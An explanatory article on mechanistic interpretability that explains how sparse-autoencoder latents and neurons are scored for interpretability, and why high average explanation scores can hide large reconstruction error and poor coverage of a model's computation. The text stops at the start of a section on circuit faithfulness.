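# Per-unit interpretability scores and how much of a model's computation they cover

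## What are neurons and dictionary latents, and how is one unit scored?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into units and working out what each one does. The units can be the network's own neurons or the latents of a sparse dictionary, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. A language model can write a short description of when a unit is active, and an explanation score measures how well that description predicts the unit's activity. The score applies to a single unit and doesn't measure coverage, which is how much of the network's activity or behaviour a set of units accounts for.

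### Neurons

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a vector of a few hundred to many thousand numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the running sum, known as the residual stream, as

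$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$'s attention block, which moves information between tokens, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately.

Inside the MLP block, a weight matrix turns the input into a longer vector, and a nonlinear function then acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of this step is the vector of hidden activations, $h$, and a neuron is one coordinate of $h$. A last matrix, the output projection, maps $h$ back to the size of the residual stream. Neuron $j$ therefore adds column $j$ of that matrix, a fixed direction, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $h_j$.

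The coordinates of the residual stream do not count as neurons here, because one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model. This does not work for $h$, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such coordinates a privileged basis. The architecture encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it.

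A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We can infer little about what the model is doing from the fact that one of them fired.

### Superposition

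The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. There is no agreed definition, but Elhage and colleagues use a working one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. If a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, it cannot give each feature its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, so some neurons have to serve several. The network can still give each feature its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, if the directions are only nearly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

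Superposition lets a network represent more features, but it causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff in a toy network that had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at about 0.31 of its strength. It registers as a negative number on the other two directions, and a ReLU removes those values. If features seldom occur together, errors of this size hurt the network less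 than the extra features help it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though no features overlap in the activations. This is partly why the group stopped trying to train models whose neurons each respond to one feature and began decomposing models after training. Treating each feature as one direction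 is also a simplification, since some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and only a few are active at once, it should be possible to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It takes an activation vector $x$, from the residual stream or from an MLP layer, and its encoder computes an activation for each latent:

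$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the directions $d_i$ are all learned. A latent thus resembles a neuron in having an activation and a direction that it adds. The model itself, however, never computes with latents; they are a description that someone fits afterwards. Training the SAE minimises

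$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the latents' activations, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) holds every direction at a fixed length, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Newer designs change the activation function. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

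Three numbers describe a dictionary:

- **Width** is the number of latents. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072.
- **L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, put the usual range at 20 to 200.
- **Dead latents** never fire. In the 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were dead on 100 million examples.

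Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the text it is tested on. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the latents in each layer never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

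One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its latents therefore approximate the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe a vector the model has already computed.

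### Describing a unit and scoring the description

A hundred thousand latents are too many to read through by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced an automated procedure and applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Later work has used it on latents with few changes. The procedure runs the model over a large body of text and records the unit's activation on every token. A language model, the explainer, then reads snippets on which the unit was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. In a separate call, a language model gets this description and some held-out text, without the activations, and predicts where the unit is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the unit's actual activations.

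In simulation scoring, the original version, the model guesses how strongly the unit activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between guessed and true activations. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Cunningham and colleagues took 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and it wrote the description. GPT-3.5 then simulated the unit on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. They skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the rarest latents have no score. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a description about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject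 or object" scored −0.11.

Mixing top fragments with random ones makes the test easier, and scores on random text alone are markedly lower. The test includes top fragments because ten fragments total only 640 tokens, and that much random text usually contains no strong activation of a rarely active unit. Even on the mixed text, most neurons scored low. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Across the whole model, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8.

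Simulation is expensive, and for a sparse unit the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat the description as a classifier. In detection scoring, a judge model reads whole snippets and uses the description to decide which of them activate the unit. Fuzzing marks some tokens in each snippet, and the judge decides whether the unit fired on them. Both scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5, and randomly assigned descriptions had a median of 0.51. The researchers used 100 active and 100 inactive snippets per unit, drawing the active ones evenly from weak to strong activations. With this sample size, detection and fuzzing cost less than a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions (0.69), ahead of simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

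A smaller detection test, with invented counts, shows how the score is calculated. The latent, an example from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and colleagues developed these methods, fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The judge gets ten active snippets, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten random inactive ones. One inactive snippet contains "do not stop", and the other nine do not contain "stop". Suppose the description is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". The judge correctly marks the six "don't stop" snippets as active but misses the four with "won't stop". It wrongly marks the "do not stop" snippet as active and correctly rejects the other nine. It is right on 6 + 9 = 15 of 20 snippets, a score of 0.75. Answering "inactive" every time would have scored 0.5.

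If we change the description to "the word 'stop'", the judge accepts all ten active snippets and makes one mistake, for a score of 0.95. This looser description scores higher than the narrow one, even though it wrongly includes bus stops, because random text rarely contains the word and so rarely exposes the error. If we replaced four of the easy inactive snippets with ones about bus stops, the loose description would fall to 15 of 20, the same as the narrow one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a test with random inactive text cannot distinguish a latent that responds to a word in general from one that responds to it only in a certain context.

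The score also depends on which snippets the explainer sees. For one latent, an explainer given only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, its description also included colloquial words such as "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The same description can also score very differently under different methods. One latent, described as verbs linking a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the judge could recognise "is" as the right word to mark but could not tell which passages would activate the latent.

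Less common variants include embedding scoring, which tests whether a text-embedding model places the description closer to active snippets than to inactive ones, and surprisal scoring, which tests whether the description makes active text easier for a language model to predict. Like detection scoring, both concern the inputs that activate a unit. Intervention scoring instead changes the unit's activation while the model writes and measures how well the description fits the effect on the output. Input-based and intervention scores can differ. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple pattern in the input accounts for when it fires. Comparisons between latents and neurons have mostly used input-based scores.

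In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. both found that dictionary latents scored higher than neurons on those measures. Anthropic announced the Bricken et al. results in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. There, the company treated the higher scores as progress towards understanding the model itself and named engineering rather than science as the next main obstacle.

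## How can most units score well while much of the computation goes unexplained?

High scores for latents would amount to an understanding of the model only if the latents also accounted for most of what the model does. A dictionary rebuilds an activation vector imperfectly, and the part it misses is the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon$. If we write the error in, the decoder's approximation becomes an exact equation:

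$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

The average explanation score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$. The error is not a latent. It has no description and therefore no score, so it can grow without lowering $\bar{s}$. The activations $f_i$ do not appear in the average either, so a latent that fires on one token in a million counts as much as one that fires on every tenth token. *SAEBench* uses a score of this kind, and the formula for it in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) has no term for reconstruction error.

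Bricken and colleagues separated interpretability from coverage when they set three conditions for a useful decomposition: we can interpret when each latent is active, we can interpret its effects on later computation, and the latents together explain a significant part of what the layer does. Input-based scores test only the first condition. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. Researchers can measure how much the latents capture by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction and checking how well the model still predicts text, but latents that do well on this test could still be unreadable. Latents with good explanation scores, in turn, might not explain most of the model.

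The reconstruction error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Each SAE averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A dictionary has many clean latents that carry little of the variance and a few unclear ones that carry most of it:

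| Part of the activations | Share of latents | Explanation score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean latents | 90% | 0.95 | 10% |
| Unclear latents | 10% | 0.55 | 60% |
| Reconstruction error | none | none | 30% |

The plain mean is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91. If we weight each part by the variance it carries and score the error as zero, the mean is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.425. Suppose the neurons of the same layer all score 0.60. They leave no error, so both of their means are 0.60. The dictionary therefore beats the neurons by 0.31 on the plain mean but trails them by 0.175 on the weighted one.

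Deleting all the unclear latents would damage the dictionary but raise its plain mean to 0.95, while the weighted mean would fall to 0.095.

The weighted mean assumes that shares of variance add up, which is true only if the parts are uncorrelated. If two latents always fire together in the same direction, each with a variance of 1, their joint variance is 4, but their separate variances add up to only half of that. Real latents often fire together, so any division of the variance among them is partly a convention.

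It also assumes that a score is the fraction of a unit explained, so that a unit scoring 0.60 is 60% understood. On a balanced detection test, however, guessing already scores 0.5. If we rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect description as 1, the clean latents get 0.90, the unclear ones 0.10 and the neurons 0.20. The plain means are then 0.82 for the dictionary and 0.20 for the neurons, and the weighted means are 0.15 and 0.20. The neurons still score higher on the weighted mean, but both scores are too low to say that we understand either set of units. The baseline also differs between tests. *SAEBench* shows the judge ten random sequences and four on which the latent is active, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 10/14, or 0.71.

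Variance is only one possible weight, and a part of the activations with little variance may still matter a lot to the output. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary with some reconstruction error may miss the features most relevant to behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes claims that people often confuse. A latent may predict the sentiment of a text, allow someone to steer the sentiment of the output, or play a part in the model's decision about sentiment, and each claim needs a different test.

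The example shows that such a dictionary is possible, not that it is typical. If we keep the scores and the 30% error but shift variance from the unclear latents to the clean ones, the dictionary overtakes the neurons once the clean latents carry about 54% of the total variance. We would have to measure a real dictionary to know whether it passes that threshold.

### What else the average leaves out

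Real latents differ greatly in how often they fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared several kinds of SAE at an L0 of 32. In the kind that uses the model's gradients, the median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens, but some fired on more than 10%, over 40 times as often. Uniform random sampling gives every latent the same chance of being included, however often it fires. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that the average interpretability of latents sampled this way can mislead because it does not penalise a dictionary for having frequent latents that are hard to interpret.

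Latents that fire often can still be readable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents firing on more than 10% of tokens are meaningful parts of the representation, some of which line up with the directions along which activations vary most. But some evidence suggests that the most important latents can score badly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores a dictionary's 100 most important latents separately from 100 random live ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that the judge ranks an active passage above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the most important latents of a standard SAE averaged only 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model judged them, and 0.669 with the roles swapped. A modified SAE raised these figures to 0.732 and 0.743, so the low scores may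 be a fault of the standard SAE that better training can partly fix.

Researchers also drop some latents before they score the rest. Bricken and colleagues left out their 168 dead latents and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. A dead latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so leaving it out hides no active part of the dictionary. But counting dead latents in a dictionary's width overstates how much it contains. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, respectively. This waste is largely avoidable. When Gao and colleagues took no precautions, up to 90% of their latents were dead and reconstruction was substantially worse. After they changed the training, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

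Researchers often score only a sample of the latents in a large dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 live latents, about 1.5% of a dictionary with 65,000. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of the unweighted mean. But if 100 latents accounted for most of the variance, the sample would include only one or two of them on average, and their scores would hardly affect that mean.

A feature with no latent is left out of the average. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah roughly estimates how many such features there might be. A dictionary that resolved 13 million features in Claude included latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, Olah reasons, Claude may have at least a hundred times as many features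 as the dictionary resolved. He adds that very rare features matter less because they seldom come up.

A latent with a high score may still not match its description most of the times it fires, if the description and the test both rely on its strongest activations. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic-script latent are Arabic, compared with 98% of those that activate it above 5. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that fires most strongly on text that nearly always refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, but also fires weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Robert Aizi objects that naming the latent after the bridge gives a false sense of security, because the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the times the latent fires.

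Aizi counts how many times a latent activates. If we add up activation strength instead, the problem looks smaller, because most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions more. They still scored latents on examples from the whole activation range, since many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one if you read just their top examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) supports this practice. It sorts latents into five groups by how accurately their activity can be predicted. In the most predictable group, accuracy stays high from the strongest activations to the weakest, while in the others it drops more sharply. Testing only top examples would therefore make the latents look more alike than they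 are.

A latent can also fire only for its concept, at every activation strength, and still miss many instances of that concept. Anthropic's researchers distinguish specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. The Arabic latent is highly specific at strong activations, but in a random sample it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another Arabic latent fired instead. Feature splitting, where several narrower latents divide a concept, and feature absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one in some cases, both produce missed instances like these.

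The usual tests seldom detect low sensitivity. To detect that a latent misses half of all Arabic text, a test would need Arabic passages that don't activate the latent, and random text contains very few. The description "Arabic script" could therefore score close to 1 for such a latent. Gao and colleagues expect overly broad descriptions to become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow, because the latents become sparser and more specific.

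Anthropic tried to measure sensitivity directly. Claude rated how relevant a given concept was to each of 160,000 text snippets, each 128 tokens long, and the researchers checked whether the corresponding latent fired on the relevant ones. They tested four latents from *Scaling Monosemanticity* but had too few examples for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The other three, which included latents for brain science and transit infrastructure, did not match their concepts perfectly. The researchers found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic, but it was unclear whether this explained all the mismatches.

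### Why coverage alone is no better a goal

Simply minimising the reconstruction error would not work, as a limiting case from Gao and colleagues shows. In this case, a dictionary has infinitely many latents, exactly one of which is active on each token. Its directions fill the activation space so densely that some latent matches any given activation vector as closely as we like. The reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1, the minimum if any latent fires, so the dictionary is ideal by both measures that SAE training tries to improve.

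It also doesn't show how the model represents anything. One latent fires on an Arabic passage about law and an unrelated latent fires on an Arabic passage about cooking, but no latent stands for Arabic or for law, so we have only a list of activation vectors. High explanation scores would not rule this out either, because a latent that fires in a single context is easy to describe, though we may not find enough examples to test it.

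*Features that Make a Difference* gives a finite version, in which a very large SAE learns one latent for every activation in its training data. Such a dictionary could have very low reconstruction error and uninformative latents. Real dictionaries are far from this extreme. Matching a 512-dimensional vector by brute force, to within a tenth of each coordinate's range, would take something like $10^{512}$ latents. But a wider dictionary can still reach a lower error just because it has more latents to choose from, so Gao and colleagues say that it is not fair to compare squared error across widths.

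Perfect reconstruction is also easy without sparsity. As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in the activations, ordered by how much variance lies along each. With every component included, PCA reconstructs the activations exactly, but nearly all the components are active on every token. A coverage figure therefore means little without the dictionary's width and L0.

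### Does it matter that neurons leave no error?

In the worked example, the neurons did well on the weighted mean partly because they left no error. They reproduce the layer's activations exactly because they are the layer's activations, and they would do so even in a network with random weights. The lack of error is therefore no evidence that neurons are good units, because they can cover the layer completely and still be unreadable.

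Neurons in ordinary models are often close to unreadable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 100 randomly sampled neurons in each of several small models. On a detection test with ten active and ten silent examples per neuron, a dense model's neurons averaged 0.565 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.61). Rescaled as before, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, that average is 0.13.

Units with complete coverage can still score well, however. The same work trained a transformer with a TopK rule inside its MLP layers, which lets only a few neurons fire at a time, and its neurons averaged 0.866. A dense model of the same width reached only 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity. The sparse model's neurons, like any neurons, leave no error. This result is more encouraging than the attempts that Bricken and colleagues gave up, though with a score of 0.866 some neurons could still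 respond to more than one thing. The approach also does not help explain a dense model that already exists.

Even if we cannot interpret a neuron in such a model, we still know when it fires, how strongly, and which direction it adds to the residual stream, so we can study it further or measure the effect of removing it. By contrast, the part of an activation that a dictionary of latents misses is a single vector, different on every token, with no units to examine. Someone who explains the model with the latents alone leaves out that vector and so explains only an approximation of the model.

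## How is a dictionary's coverage measured?

Researchers measure how closely a dictionary approximates a model by comparing activations, predictions, or the steps that lead to a single output. A dictionary can do well on one comparison and badly on another. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of open dictionaries from Google DeepMind, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. They list as open problems how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

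### Variance unexplained

The most direct comparison is between the activations and their reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a dictionary that always output the mean would have an FVU of 1. Many papers give $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$ instead and call it variance explained.

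In this average, each direction in the activation space counts in proportion to its variance, which causes trouble if one direction has nearly all of it. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, more or less regardless of the text. These massive activations attract attention from other tokens, so they seem to have a function in the model, but they carry little information about what the text means. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined the middle layers of ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If that direction's share of the variance is $w_1$ and the dictionary reconstructs it almost exactly, then

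$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the same ratio for everything outside that direction. With $w_1 = 0.9$, a dictionary could lose half of everything else and still explain 95% of the variance. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

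The effect is most extreme in Qwen. In the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the FVU outside the main direction is only about 2.1 times the total FVU, and in some other released dictionaries normalisation has largely removed the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations are mainly on the first token of a text, and leaving out that token lowers the main direction's share from 97% to 3%.

Even without this distortion, FVU can be a poor measure of how much a dictionary affects the model's output. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that a higher L0 hardly changed the variance explained but generally preserved the model's predictions better. In Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries in layers 2 to 4 harmed the predictions much more than those in the first two layers, although the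 variance explained remained substantial throughout the network.

A dictionary's score on one measure also doesn't determine its score on the other. McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries harmed predictions more than dictionaries for MLP or attention outputs with about the same FVU. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, while an MLP output is a single addition to it. Among the Qwen3 dictionaries, however, those for attention outputs did worst. The dictionary's design matters too. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same squared error and an L0 of 128, TopK dictionaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than other designs did.

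### The rise in prediction loss

To measure the effect on predictions, researchers splice the dictionary into the model, so that the later layers work from the reconstruction instead of the original activations. The usual measure of prediction quality is cross-entropy,

$$H = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

which is lower for better predictions. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss and $H^*$ the spliced model's, the damage is the difference $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$.

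Cross-entropy compares each model with the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models with each other, over every token $t$ that could come next:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t p_{\text{orig}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(t)}{p^*(t)}$$

The rise in loss can be zero even when the KL divergence is not. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the intact model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.2 in another. If the spliced model gives 0.2 and 0.5 instead, its average cross-entropy is the same, so the loss doesn't rise. The KL divergence averages 0.21 because the predictions changed in both places.

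Both measures average over tokens, so a rise in loss of 0.05 could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or a rise of 5 on one token in a hundred and no change on the rest. A low KL divergence also does not guarantee that a dictionary describes the activations well, because its reconstruction can differ from them and still lead the later layers to the right output. This matters for the few Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that were given a short extra round of training to reduce KL divergence directly.

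### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own. Many papers therefore put it on a scale that runs from a model with its activations set to zero, whose loss is $H_0$, to the intact model. Karvonen and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the activations raises it to 12.0, and replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction raises it only to 2.2. The loss recovered is (2.2 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0) = 0.98, or 98%.

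This score looks nearly perfect because the zeroed model is so bad. Guessing at random among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.5, and the zeroed model in this example does even worse. A splice that raised the loss to 3.0 would still score 90%, although the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 0.14 to 0.05. If the baseline were instead a much smaller language model with a loss of 3.0, the original dictionary would score 80%.

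The score is most inflated in the residual stream, where zeroing wipes out everything the earlier layers computed. Zeroing one MLP layer might raise the loss only from 2.0 to 2.1. A dictionary for that layer with a spliced loss of 2.05 would score 50%, even though it raises the loss by only a quarter as much as the dictionary that scored 98%. We therefore cannot compare scores between layers or models without knowing the losses used to calculate them.

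Dictionaries with similar loss recovered can also have very different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the version trained on 5 million tokens had only modestly lower loss recovered than the 500-million-token version, and the 50-million-token version came very close. But only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched latents in the 500-million-token version.

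### Pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, the amount of compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced model. When they inserted their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

These two numbers are compatible because prediction loss falls very slowly as compute grows. A common way to describe this is a scaling curve,

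$$H(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute would get below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to a family of models. Solving for the compute that matches the spliced loss gives

$$\frac{C^*}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{H_{\text{orig}} - E}{H^* - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

For the losses of 2.0 and 2.2 in the earlier example, assuming $E = 1.0$ and $\alpha = 0.08$, the ratio is $(1.0/1.2)^{12.5}$, or about 0.10. The spliced model recovers 98% of the loss but performs only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the original compute.

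Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued that linear loss scales give a false impression of how good reconstructions are, because the last improvements in loss are the hardest to achieve. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. On the curve above, the first would leave less than 0.02% of the model's compute, and the second about 19%. Bushnaq adds that a dictionary could capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. He considers loss recovered the worst of the common measures, because readers cannot work out the damage without the intact and zeroed losses, which papers do not always report. He guessed that most dictionaries would leave between a hundredth and a tenth of the original compute, though he found the published scores hard to convert into compute.

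His point about the scale is right, and the GPT-4 result supports it, but the compute figure depends heavily on the curve. With $\alpha = 0.15$ instead of 0.08, the same rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would leave 30% of the compute rather than 10%. Fitting the curve well requires a series of models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but outside researchers rarely have one for the models they study. Fitting a curve for a chat model is harder still, because its later training does not aim at predicting ordinary text. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour, so longer texts could give a different figure.

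Keeping 10% of the compute also doesn't mean keeping 10% of the features. Suppose a model knows 100,000 obscure facts, each of which matters on one token in ten million and lowers the loss there by 3. Losing all of them would raise the average loss by 0.03, which on the first curve leaves 69% of the compute. Losing a single grammatical feature that lowers the loss by 1 on every twentieth token would do more damage, raising the average by 0.05 and leaving 54%. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute might also share most of GPT-4's common features, and GPT-4 with a dictionary inserted might not fail in the same places as that smaller model. The compute figure is a better guide than loss recovered to how serious the damage is, but it doesn't identify what the dictionary missed.

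The GPT-4 result dates from 2024, and newer work mostly uses other measures, so it is hard to say whether dictionaries have improved on 10%. McDougall and colleagues and He and colleagues evaluate their dictionaries by the rise in loss and by variance. Ghosh and colleagues use loss recovered, but their scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 98.2%, because the intact and zeroed losses differ between models.

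### Dictionaries in many layers at once

All these figures are for one dictionary in one layer. Following a computation through the model requires dictionaries in many layers, and Bushnaq warned that inserting them all could degrade the model further. The total loss may not equal the sum of the individual losses. It could be smaller if two dictionaries miss the same information, since the second would then do little extra harm, but it could also be larger because each dictionary after the first receives activations that earlier errors have made different from its training data.

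In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP layer of a small 18-layer language model at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder had 10 million latents and an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With it in place, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those on which the original model was correct but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

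That result does not separate compounding from the damage that individual layers would do by themselves. A second experiment gives more direct evidence of compounding. The researchers made the same change to the activations in the original model and in a version built from the latents, with its reconstruction errors corrected for that prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

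### Faithfulness and completeness on one task

To explain a single behaviour, a researcher can choose a set of units, called a circuit, and measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for. This may not require a dictionary that works on all text. Arora and colleagues do this for subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should assign "are" a higher probability than "is". They measure the strength of this preference as the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities.

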